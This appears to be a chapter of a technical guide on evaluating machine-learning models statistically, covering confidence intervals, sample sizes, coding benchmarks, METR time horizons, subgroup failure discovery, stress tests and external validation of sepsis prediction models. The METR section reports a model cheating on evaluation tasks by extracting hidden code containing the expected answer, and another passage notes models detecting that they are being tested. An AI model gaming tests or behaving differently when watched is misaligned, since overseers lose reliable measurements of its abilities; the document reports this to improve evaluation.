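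A simulator can shape a dataset's distribution, as it did in the German collision-avoidance data. About 30 seconds before the closest approach, software automatically carried out the advised manoeuvre, so the climb rates reflect how the software flies. Human pilots might react later or more gently. Stefani and colleagues did not compare the simulated encounters with recorded flights, so their results are not evidence that the simulation is realistic. They recommend replacing the assumed targets with distributions from air-traffic surveillance data.

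Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe work by de Gelder and colleagues, who compared the joint distribution of driving parameters in generated scenarios with that in real driving. This comparison can reveal unrealistic situations, such as vehicles braking harder than they normally do, but not unrealistic camera images. To check the images, a developer can reproduce recorded situations in the simulator and run the model on both versions. If the model misses 6% of the signs in the real images and 2% in the simulated ones, the simulation is too easy and would understate the error rate. Similar error rates would be encouraging, but the model might still fail on different images in each version, so the developer should compare the results pair by pair. This check is possible only for conditions that somebody has recorded. For the rare situations where simulation would help most, developers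 have to assume that the simulator is as realistic as it was in the situations they could check.

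## Estimating the error rate from test results

If a road-sign model makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 test images, its error rate on those images is exactly 5%. This result is only evidence about its error rate in operation, which may differ. The evidence is valid only if the images are new to both the model and its developers, the images are independent of one another, the labels are correct, and the developer knows how the sample relates to operation. If all these conditions hold, the remaining uncertainty comes from the random selection of test images, and it is the easiest part to calculate.

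### Confidence intervals and the rule of three

A second test on 1,000 fresh images would probably give a slightly different result. If the true error rate is p and the test has n independent cases, the measured rate varies from test to test with a standard deviation known as the standard error:

Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The developer doesn't know the true error rate p but can substitute the measured 5%, which gives a standard error of 0.69 percentage points. About 95% of tests produce a measured rate within 1.96 standard errors of p, so the 95% confidence interval is 5% ± 1.35 points, or roughly 3.6% to 6.4%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many images.

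The formula breaks down when mistakes are rare. For a model with no mistakes on ten images, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. A better upper bound is the highest error rate at which so good a result would still occur 5% of the time. With no failures in n trials, this rate solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a model makes no mistakes on 100 images, the upper bound on its error rate is about 3%.

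The emergency-braking requirement allows 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations, so a test without any misses has to include 3 / 0.0002 = 15,000 operations. A longer test can tolerate a few misses:

| Misses allowed in the test | Operations needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 31% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 39% |
| 5 | 52,600 | 57% |
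| 10 | 84,800 | 77% |

In every row, a detector exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. The shortest test costs the least, but it would reject a detector with half the allowed miss rate nearly four times out of five. The developer has to choose the row before the test starts. Otherwise, after a first miss, they will be tempted to keep testing until the detector passes, and each extra check raises the chance of accepting a bad detector above 5%.

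### Sample size for the per-image miss rate

The people building the detector will mostly measure its miss rate on single images, which may be at most 12.4% in truth and 10% in the test. Pai takes half the gap between these figures, 0.012, as the tolerance, and accepts a probability of 0.001 that the measured rate is off by more than that. Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages of independent values between 0 and 1, gives

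Probability of a larger deviation ≤ 2 × e^(−2 × n × tolerance²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.001 and solving for n yields 26,393 images. The normal approximation, which treats the measured rates as a bell curve around p, gives a much smaller number:

n = 3.29² × p × (1 − p) / tolerance²

A normally distributed estimate falls more than 3.29 standard errors from its mean with a probability of 0.001. With p = 0.1, the formula gives about 6,800 images.

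Most of the difference comes from what each method assumes about p. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, so it must allow for the worst case, p = 0.5, where p × (1 − p) is 0.25 instead of 0.09. That accounts for a factor of 2.8. The remaining factor of 1.4 arises because Hoeffding's guarantee holds for every sample size, while the normal curve is only an approximation. Pai calls the larger figure pessimistic and suggests the normal approximation as an alternative where its assumptions hold. With thousands of images and a miss rate near 10%, the approximation is accurate enough. A careful developer would still plan for p = 0.124, the rate the test is meant to rule out, which raises the number of images needed to about 8,200.

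The choice of 0.001 is less well founded. Pai relates it to the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but that objective limits how often the system fails in service, while 0.001 is the chance that a developer draws the wrong conclusion from one test. Accepting 0.05, as in the intervals above, would reduce the normal approximation's figure to 2,400 images.

### Correlated images

All these figures count independent images, but the detector takes 12 images within about 1.2 seconds on each approach. If a test consists of groups of m images, and r is the correlation between the errors on two images from the same group, then n images carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

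Effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If the correlation r is 0, every image counts in full, and if r is 1, each approach counts as a single image. For 12 images per approach and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 6.5. The developer then needs about 44,000 images instead of 6,800, from almost 3,700 approaches. Someone who tested only 6,800 images and ignored the correlation would report a confidence interval 2.5 times too narrow.

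The developer can estimate r from the test by checking whether misses cluster in certain approaches. The bootstrap is another method, and it doesn't need the formula. The developer repeatedly draws whole approaches at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the miss rate each time. The spread of these rates shows the uncertainty, including the part due to correlation within an approach. If several approaches took place at one airport on the same morning, the developer should draw whole mornings instead.

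Hoeffding's inequality also works when the images within an approach are correlated. The share of images missed in one approach lies between 0 and 1, so it applies to approaches as well as to images. It then requires 26,393 approaches, or about 317,000 images, however strong the correlation.

### Reweighting the results

Correcting the proportions of a test set with weights makes the result less precise. Take the road-sign model with a test set of 900 day images and 100 night images, and the haulage company that does half its driving at night. Each day image gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 and each night image a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. A common formula for the loss is

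Effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

This gives 360, so the 1,000 images carry about as much information as 360 images in the right proportions, because the 100 night images now account for half the result.

The formula assumes that errors vary equally in both groups, which is optimistic here. With errors on 2% of day images and 20% of night images, the reweighted error rate is 11%, with a margin of ±3.9 percentage points. A sample of about 240 images in the right proportions would give the same margin.

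A test set whose proportions differ from those in operation can also reduce the margin of error. If the developer tests 740 night images and 260 day images and then reweights the results to match operation, the margin is ±1.7 points, compared with ±1.9 for 1,000 images sampled in operational proportions. The margin is smaller because errors vary most among night images. If the shares of night and day images in operation are unknown, no interval calculated from the test images applies to operation.

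### Faulty tests and leaked answers in a coding benchmark

A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but does not correct wrong reference answers. These are a particular problem for models that write software, because many different programs can be correct. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, therefore uses automatic tests instead of reference answers. Each problem comes from an issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue description and the project's code, and succeeds if its repair passes tests it cannot see.

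OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description. In one case, the tests imported a function by name, so a correct repair that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

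If no correct repair could pass those 82 problems, a flawless programmer would score 83.6% on the whole set. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the faulty tests could account for most of the gap to 100%. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose the 138 problems that models had failed. For the same reason, the audit was unlikely to find tests that let wrong repairs through. The faults were present even though three experts had independently reviewed every problem before the set's release in 2024.

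Leaked answers, by contrast, raise the score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some of them.

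Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in a test without having seen the answers, and has memorised the answers to a random 20% of them. It will score 20% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. Correcting the score requires knowing which answers the model has memorised. Questioning the model does not settle this, because a model that fails to recite an answer may still have learned from it. Testing on new problems that have never been public is safer but expensive.

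OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 problems are broken. If those were all impossible, no model could score much above 70%, yet the best had reached 80.3%, so models must be passing some of the broken ones. One explanation is that some tests accept incomplete repairs, which the engineers who reviewed the set named as the main fault in 9.4% of all the problems. Because broken problems can either lower or raise scores, it is uncertain whether the scores are too low or too high overall.

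### Tuning against the test set

Choosing between versions of a model by their test scores favours lucky ones, just as choosing by validation scores does. Suppose a team tests 100 versions on the same 1,000 cases, and each version has a true error rate of 10%. If their errors were independent, the best version would have a measured error rate of about 7.6% by luck alone. Real versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

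If the team finalizes all 100 versions before testing any of them, a larger test can compensate for the number of versions. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each version, and the chance that at least one result is misleading is at most 100 times the chance for a single result. For Pai's tolerance and probability, this raises the number of images from 26,393 to about 42,400. The calculation no longer applies once the team uses one result to design the next version, because the new version may then suit the peculiarities of these images.

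Testing the final version on a fresh test set avoids the problem. Teams should also record how many times they have used each set, because a reader cannot judge a score of 7.6% without knowing whether it came from the first attempt or the hundredth.

### Repeated runs of a language model

A language model can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next, so a single run per question adds noise. Repeating the runs reduces this noise, but it is a poor substitute for more questions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, runs each of its tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never succeeded on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

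If "sometimes" means half the time, the correlation between two runs of the same task is 2/3. The formula for correlated images then gives 6 / (1 + 5 × 2/3), so six runs of a task count as about 1.4 independent ones. Six runs on each of 100 tasks therefore estimate the error rate about as precisely as one run on each of 140 tasks. Unlimited runs on the same 100 tasks would be equivalent to one run on each of 150 tasks at most.

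The developer also has to state how the runs are combined into a score. A model that solves a task half the time has a 98% chance of solving it at least once in six runs, but only a 2% chance of solving it in all six. If users will see a single answer, the relevant figure is the average over runs that use the same settings as in operation.

### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measurements involve most of these difficulties. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long a human expert needs. METR tests a model on software tasks of different lengths, fits a falling S-shaped curve to its success rate, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

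A model's horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long, and its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is five hours. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is 75 minutes. The 99% horizon is about three minutes. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% but not for 99%. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be more sensitive to broken tasks. If one task in a hundred is broken, even a perfect model fails 1% of the test. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but applying that trend to 99% is an extrapolation.

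Scoring rules can matter even more. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
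| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is right for a user who needs work done within the rules, but it may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so the remaining tasks were no longer the sample METR had chosen.

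The newest models also succeed on most of METR's tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. On the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and an early GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR attributes such differences mainly to the changed tasks and random noise. It now considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

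With so few long tasks, the curve is hard to fit reliably, because the fit needs failures to show where the model stops succeeding. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an extreme example, for a model that must answer without writing out its reasoning. On a collection of mostly short tasks, the estimated time horizon was 150 minutes. When the researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that the model would fail them all, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes.

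The measurements of how long humans take to complete the tasks are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that including this uncertainty widens the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate. The reanalysis could not rule out a bias from stronger people attempting the harder tasks.

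METR extended its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the additions include much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. Such tasks resemble real work more closely, but the reference answer is a matter of opinion, so reviewers may disagree about it.

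Whether horizons apply to real work depends on which tasks were sampled. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work because a computer has to be able to score them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons in practice, and that the gap is growing. Those data are also selective, since employees choose which tasks to give a model. But they are still closer to actual use than a suite of self-contained tasks, and a company planning to use a model should collect similar data from its own work.

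### Failure rates too low to test

Even a perfectly designed test can take too long to carry out when the failures are very rare, as the worst ones often are. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much driving such a test would require for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires data on nearly a hundred deaths. If the developer changes the software in the meantime, the earlier miles count only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one.

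Engineers have since looked for ways to test with fewer miles. Less serious accidents are much more frequent, so a fleet can measure their rate sooner. To demonstrate a rate no higher than Kalra and Paddock's figure of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, a fleet needs to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury. But to draw conclusions about deaths from this, the developer has to assume that software causes deaths and injuries in the same ratio as human drivers. A system that brakes well in traffic but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian at high speed would cause few injuries but a disproportionate number of deaths.

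Developers can also concentrate testing on dangerous situations, on a track or in simulation. Suppose the sign detector fails only when the sun is low, and the sun is low in 1% of approaches. The detector could then miss 2% of the signs in low sun and still meet the overall limit of 2 in 10,000, so about 150 low-sun approaches without a miss would be enough, instead of 15,000 ordinary ones. But the developer has to know that the other 99% of approaches add almost no failures. Showing by testing that they add less than half the permitted failures would take about 30,000 approaches.

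Some engineers combine the test results with their prior belief about the detector. If they were already 90% sure that it practically never misses a sign, and the only alternative was a miss rate at the limit, about 3,700 operations without a miss, a quarter of the original number, would make them 95% sure. The calculation is correct, but fewer operations are enough only because of the initial 90% confidence, which 3,700 operations can barely check. The engineers need separate evidence for that confidence, such as the service record of similar detectors.

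Redundancy allows each component to have a higher error rate. If two detectors each miss 1 sign in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same sign only once in a million, and 3,000 trials without a miss would support each detector's rate. But if a tenth of one detector's misses come from glare that also blinds the other, both will miss about 1 sign in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Testing the detectors separately would not reveal this, and confirming the one-in-a-million rate by testing them together would take three million trials.

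## Finding the conditions in which the model fails

A model's overall error rate can be acceptable even when the model is unreliable in one condition. Suppose a road-sign model makes 26 mistakes on 1,000 test images. Its error rate of 2.6% is below the 5% its users can tolerate. But 20 of the images show rainy nights, and the model gets 6 of those wrong. Its error rate is 30% on rainy nights and about 2% on the other 980 images.

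With so few images, the 95% confidence interval for rainy nights runs from about 12% to 54%, but even the low end is more than twice the limit. The developer would need about 320 images of rainy nights to know the rate to within 5 percentage points. A more precise overall figure would not have revealed the problem, because rainy nights make up only 2% of the images.

Developers have several ways to find the conditions in which a model fails, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least effort. They first break down the existing test results by known conditions, then look for errors that share a feature nobody recorded. Next, they alter the inputs until performance drops, and finally they test the model in places that supplied no training data.

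### Breaking the results down by known conditions

Epic Systems, whose software keeps the patient records of many American hospitals, supplies a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. It alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version at three hospitals in the Boston area. The overall AUC was 0.86, but the results differed by age:

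| Age | Hospital stays | Stays with sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged | Other stays flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 0.7% | 35% | 0.8% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 2.7% | 59% | 9% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 7.0% | 67% | 32% | 0.75 |
| All | 31,951 | 3.3% | 62% | 12% | 0.86 |

In the table, the model raises a false alert in almost a third of stays without sepsis among the oldest patients, and it misses nearly two thirds of the sepsis cases among the youngest. The youngest group has the highest AUC, but few of its sepsis cases reach the alert threshold. A developer who compared only the AUCs would have noticed the problem in the oldest group and overlooked the one in the youngest. The miss rate in the youngest group is less certain, because that group had just 54 cases of sepsis.

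The more subgroups a developer checks, the more likely they are to find a difference that is due to chance. Suppose a developer checks 100 subgroups and flags any whose error count would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Even if the model's true error rate is the same in every subgroup, the developer will flag about five.

Luck is a poor explanation for the six errors in 20 rainy-night images, even after 100 comparisons. If the true error rate there were 2.6%, six or more errors would occur in about one of every 110,000 such tests. Three errors in 20 would be much weaker evidence. At the same error rate, each group of 20 would have a 1.4% chance of three or more errors, so one or two of 100 such groups would be expected to reach that number by luck.

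To separate real failures from false alarms, the developer collects new images for each flagged condition and applies the same rule again. At most about one in twenty false alarms will be flagged a second time, whereas a condition with a true error rate of 30% has a 96% chance of producing at least three errors in 20 new images. The new images also give a fairer estimate of the error rate than the first sample, because the developer picked the condition for its bad result in that sample.

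If the developer can't get new data, they can divide the 5% threshold by the number of subgroups and flag only results with a probability below 0.05%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but a group of 20 images must then contain five errors, instead of three, to be flagged. With groups of that size, the check would miss about a quarter of conditions with a true error rate of 30%.

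### Looking for groups that nobody has labelled

If a model's errors come from scratched signs and nobody recorded the scratches, breaking the errors down by weather won't reveal the cause. Automatic subgroup discovery searches for groups of inputs on which the model does badly. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes two approaches. For data in tables, programs such as SliceFinder and SliceLine search for the combinations of recorded values with the worst results. For images, another model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, and an algorithm then looks for clusters that contain many errors.

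Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, tested the second approach on chest X-ray classifiers with deliberate faults. In one case, the training images linked tubes and other devices with healthy lungs, so the classifier learned to overlook collapsed lungs in patients with devices. In another, the training data contained hardly any side views of enlarged hearts. In the third, 30% of the frontal images that showed a disease had wrong labels.

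They then measured how many of the ten images most typical of a discovered group had the planted attribute. For comparison, they calculated the share of all misclassified images that had it:

| Planted fault | All errors together | Groups found from images alone | Best combination of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices linked with healthy lungs | 47% | 57% | 64% (images and metadata) |
| Too few side views | 30% | 62% | 91% (metadata) |
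| Wrong labels on frontal images | 67% | 67% | 74% (reports and metadata) |

The 91% is less impressive than it looks, because the metadata include whether an X-ray is a side view. The figures are also optimistic because the method returned up to five groups per run and the researchers counted only the one with the highest score. They could identify that group only because they had planted the fault, whereas a developer with a real model would have to investigate every group.

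The failing images made up 20% of each test set, ten times the share of rainy nights in the road-sign example. Even so, when the method used only metadata to look for the wrong labels, more than half the runs produced no valid group. Raising the share to 30% improved the results for every combination of data. The method therefore seems least reliable for small groups, which are also the easiest to overlook in an average.

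Someone still has to work out what the images in a group have in common. Zhang (2025) notes in *GH-ESD* that the groups are often regions of the embedding space that match no concept a person would recognise. Liu and colleagues make this easier by listing words that are unusually frequent in the records of the failing images. For the wrongly labelled images the word was "portable", because portable machines take frontal images. A reader who didn't know this might have blamed the machines. *VISLIX* (2025) adds that methods built for whole images are poorly suited to object detection, where the object and its immediate surroundings matter most.

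A group of cases in which an algorithm finds a high error rate is at first only a hypothesis. The algorithm has in effect compared a huge number of possible groups, and some can have high error rates by chance. The developer should therefore name the suspected condition, collect new cases of it and test the model on them.

### Altering the inputs

A stress test measures performance on inputs that the developer has made harder. The developer takes test images with known answers, adds blur in steps, and records the error rate at each step. Suppose the road-sign model is wrong on 2% of sharp images, 3% with a blur of 2 pixels, 4% with 4 pixels, 11% with 6 and 35% with 8. If the highest acceptable error rate is 5%, the model is acceptable at 4 pixels of blur but not at 6. The developer then has to find out at which speeds and light levels the camera produces more than 4 pixels of blur.

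The developer can grade noise, darkness and low contrast in the same way. Sensor faults need their own tests, for example with dead pixels, a repeated old frame or a missing blood result. Since faults can occur together, the developer should also test some of them in combination.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, applied existing stress tests to two image classifiers. These are their accuracies at the strongest level of each alteration:

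| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT, a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 46.2% |

Both models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. But ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when the brightness changed and almost none when the contrast fell, which illustrates why one stress test cannot replace another.

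Artificial alterations cover only the difficulties that somebody thought of, and a blur filter may not reproduce the blur from a vibrating camera. D'Amour and colleagues therefore also used ObjectNet, a collection of unaltered photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and surroundings. ResNet-50 identified only 25.9% of them correctly, and BiT 52.0%.

Another kind of stress test doesn't require the correct answer. The developer changes a detail that should make no difference and checks whether the output changes. D'Amour and colleagues used language models to score how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking". A model that does not associate the profession with either sex should give both pairs the same score on average. This test reveals inconsistency, but a model that is consistently wrong will pass.

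### Searching for failures in a simulator

When there are many conditions, the developer cannot try every combination. If one combination in 10,000 makes the system fail, the developer needs about 30,000 random trials for a 95% chance of finding a failure. A simulator can run that many, but a search algorithm may need far fewer because it uses near misses to choose later trials.

The aircraft needs 66 metres to stop before a No Entry sign. In the first simulated approach, the system confirms the sign at 80 metres, which leaves a margin of 14 metres. The algorithm lowers the sun slightly, and the margin shrinks to 8 metres. It keeps that change and adds dirt to the lens. The system now confirms the sign at 65 metres, one metre too late, and the developer has a failure to investigate.

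The search works well if the margin shrinks gradually as conditions approach a failure. The margin provides little guidance towards an isolated failure, such as one caused by a single advertisement that resembles a sign. The share of simulated runs that fail is not an error rate, because the algorithm is designed to find bad conditions. A failure may also come from a fault in the simulator, so the developer should try to reproduce it with real equipment where this is safe.

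Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that a single field demonstration may not expose a military model's weak points, and that a model may need thousands of simulated missions or other test cases. They do not measure how many failures a simulator finds. Recent language models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in tests less representative of their behaviour in use.

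### Models with equal scores that fail differently

Suppose every stop sign in the training and test data is both red and octagonal. One model may learn to rely on colour and another on shape, and they will have the same test score. The model that relies on colour will fail more often at dusk, when colours fade. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training procedure can produce many models that differ in this way but have equally good test scores.

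Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. On unaltered images, the copies' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, with some copies scoring around 15% and others around 24%. The researchers found no clear relation between a copy's score on unaltered images and its score on altered ones. Choosing the copy that scored best on unaltered images would therefore have been little better than choosing at random for altered images.

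Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting values of their final training stage. Their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the difference in size was unlikely to explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

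The evidence for a skin-disease model is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues checked whether accuracy varied more between the copies on each of four skin types than on random groups of the same size. It did for one type, with p = 0.03. If there were no real effect, four independent comparisons would produce at least one result that small about 11% of the time. The researchers call these results exploratory.

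Retraining a model several times helps a developer distinguish failures that all the copies share from failures that only some have. Some skin-cancer models, for example, have relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks improve the score on ordinary test data, so every well-trained copy is likely to use them, and the developer has to change the data. If the copies differ widely in stress tests, some may already behave as required. The developer can then choose a copy by its stress-test results, but has to confirm the choice on new stress-test data because the copy may have done well by chance.

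Training ten copies of a large model from scratch is often too expensive. Repeating only the final stage is cheaper but can miss some of the variation between copies. D'Amour and colleagues found that language models also differed according to the random seed used in their first training stage. A stress-test result applies only to the trained copy that was tested, so the developer has to repeat the tests after retraining the model, even on the same data.

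### Testing at sites that supplied no training data

External validation tests a finished model on data from a site that played no part in its development. It can reveal problems caused by differences in equipment, patients or working habits that nobody thought to simulate. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the first version of Epic's sepsis model when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's health system (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). They compared its scores during 38,455 hospital stays with records of who had developed sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

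Much of the gap may come from the definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. Sepsis that a doctor had already recognised could therefore count as a successful prediction. The Michigan researchers used a stricter definition and excluded scores from after the intervention. One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Because both the hospital and the definition changed, the comparison cannot show how much performance was lost by moving to a new site.

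Later studies also found weaknesses in the first version. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. In its main analysis, only 14.7% of sepsis cases came within six hours after an alert. A study of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

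Epic released the second version in 2022 and allowed hospitals to tune it to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems and found that it outperformed the first version at every site:

| Model | Where tested | Encounters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
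| Epic, version 1 | Michigan, 2018–2019 | 38,455 | 0.63 |
| Epic, version 1 | Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 227,091 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Epic, version 2, tuned locally | The same four health systems | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Epic, version 2, not tuned | Three hospitals near Boston, 2024 | 31,951 | 0.86 |
| Sepsis Watch | Four sites of Summa Health, 2020–2021 | 205,005 | 0.91–0.96 |

The studies did not all define sepsis in the same way, so small differences between their results mean little. In the four-system study, every site had tuned the model to its own patients, so the results do not show how the model performs at a site where it has not been tuned. Staff also saw the alerts and may have ordered more tests and antibiotics as a result, which could have affected who counted as a sepsis case. The researchers consider a large effect unlikely because sepsis rates stayed close to their historical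 levels.

Although the AUC was acceptable, the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases differed between systems. It was a score of 14 in one system and 37 in another. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis.

Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned version while it ran silently, so its scores could not influence the staff. The AUC of 0.86 in their preprint comes from counting each hospital stay once. When they compared each hour's score with what happened in the next eight hours, the average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

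Counting by stay makes the model look better partly because it ignores false alerts given long before sepsis begins. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave sooner, which gives the model less time to raise a false alert. Staff who must respond to each alert need the hourly result, but the result by stay may be more useful to a hospital that only wants a daily list of patients to watch.

Models can also work well at new sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Sepsis Watch, which was developed at Duke Health, in Summa Health's emergency departments. Its AUC was above 0.9 at all four sites. This is encouraging for similar hospitals, but the sites all belong to one organisation, and the model still needs to be tested at different kinds of hospital.

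### Drawing a map of the conditions

The developer can enter the results in a map that marks each condition as supported, unsupported or untested. A condition is supported if the whole confidence interval lies below the permitted error rate, and unsupported if the whole interval lies above it. Everything else counts as untested, including conditions with too few cases to decide. For the road-sign model with a limit of 5%, the map might look like this:

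| Condition | Errors / images | Error rate (95% interval) | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 8 / 600 | 1.3% (0.6–2.6%) | Supported |
| Rainy day | 3 / 200 | 1.5% (0.3–4.3%) | Supported |
| Dry night | 9 / 180 | 5.0% (2.3–9.3%) | Untested: too few images |
| Rainy night | 6 / 20 | 30% (12–54%) | Unsupported |
| Snow | 0 / 0 | Unknown | Untested |

These are the same 1,000 images and 26 mistakes as at the start of the section. Testers need more images of dry nights before they can call that condition supported or unsupported. They have no images of snow and need to collect some, because good results in rain don't show how the model performs in snow.

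The other searches add detail to the map. A stress test can split the dry-day images at a blur of 4 pixels, and an external validation adds the site as a condition. The developer should split a condition only when evidence shows that its error rate varies, because each split leaves fewer images per row. A large map will also contain some mistakes, because with 95% intervals, a condition whose true error rate is above the limit has up to a 2.5% chance of being marked as supported. The developer should therefore retest the rows where a mistake would do the most harm.

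The map should also show how often each condition occurs, because one that sounds minor can affect many cases. Epic advises against relying on its second version during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so that condition belongs under "unsupported". In the four-system study, it applied to between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site.

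## Checking the model's own estimates of its uncertainty

An error rate for dry nights describes dry nights as a group, so it can't show whether the model has misread the sign now in front of the car. Most classifiers also give each output a score that looks like the probability that the output is correct, such as 97% for "speed limit 50". Developers have to test whether these scores match the true probabilities, because ordinary training does not ensure that they do.

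### Where confidence scores come from

A neural network that classifies images first computes a raw score z for each possible answer. It then converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

Confidence in answer k = e^(z_k) / sum over all answers j of e^(z_j)

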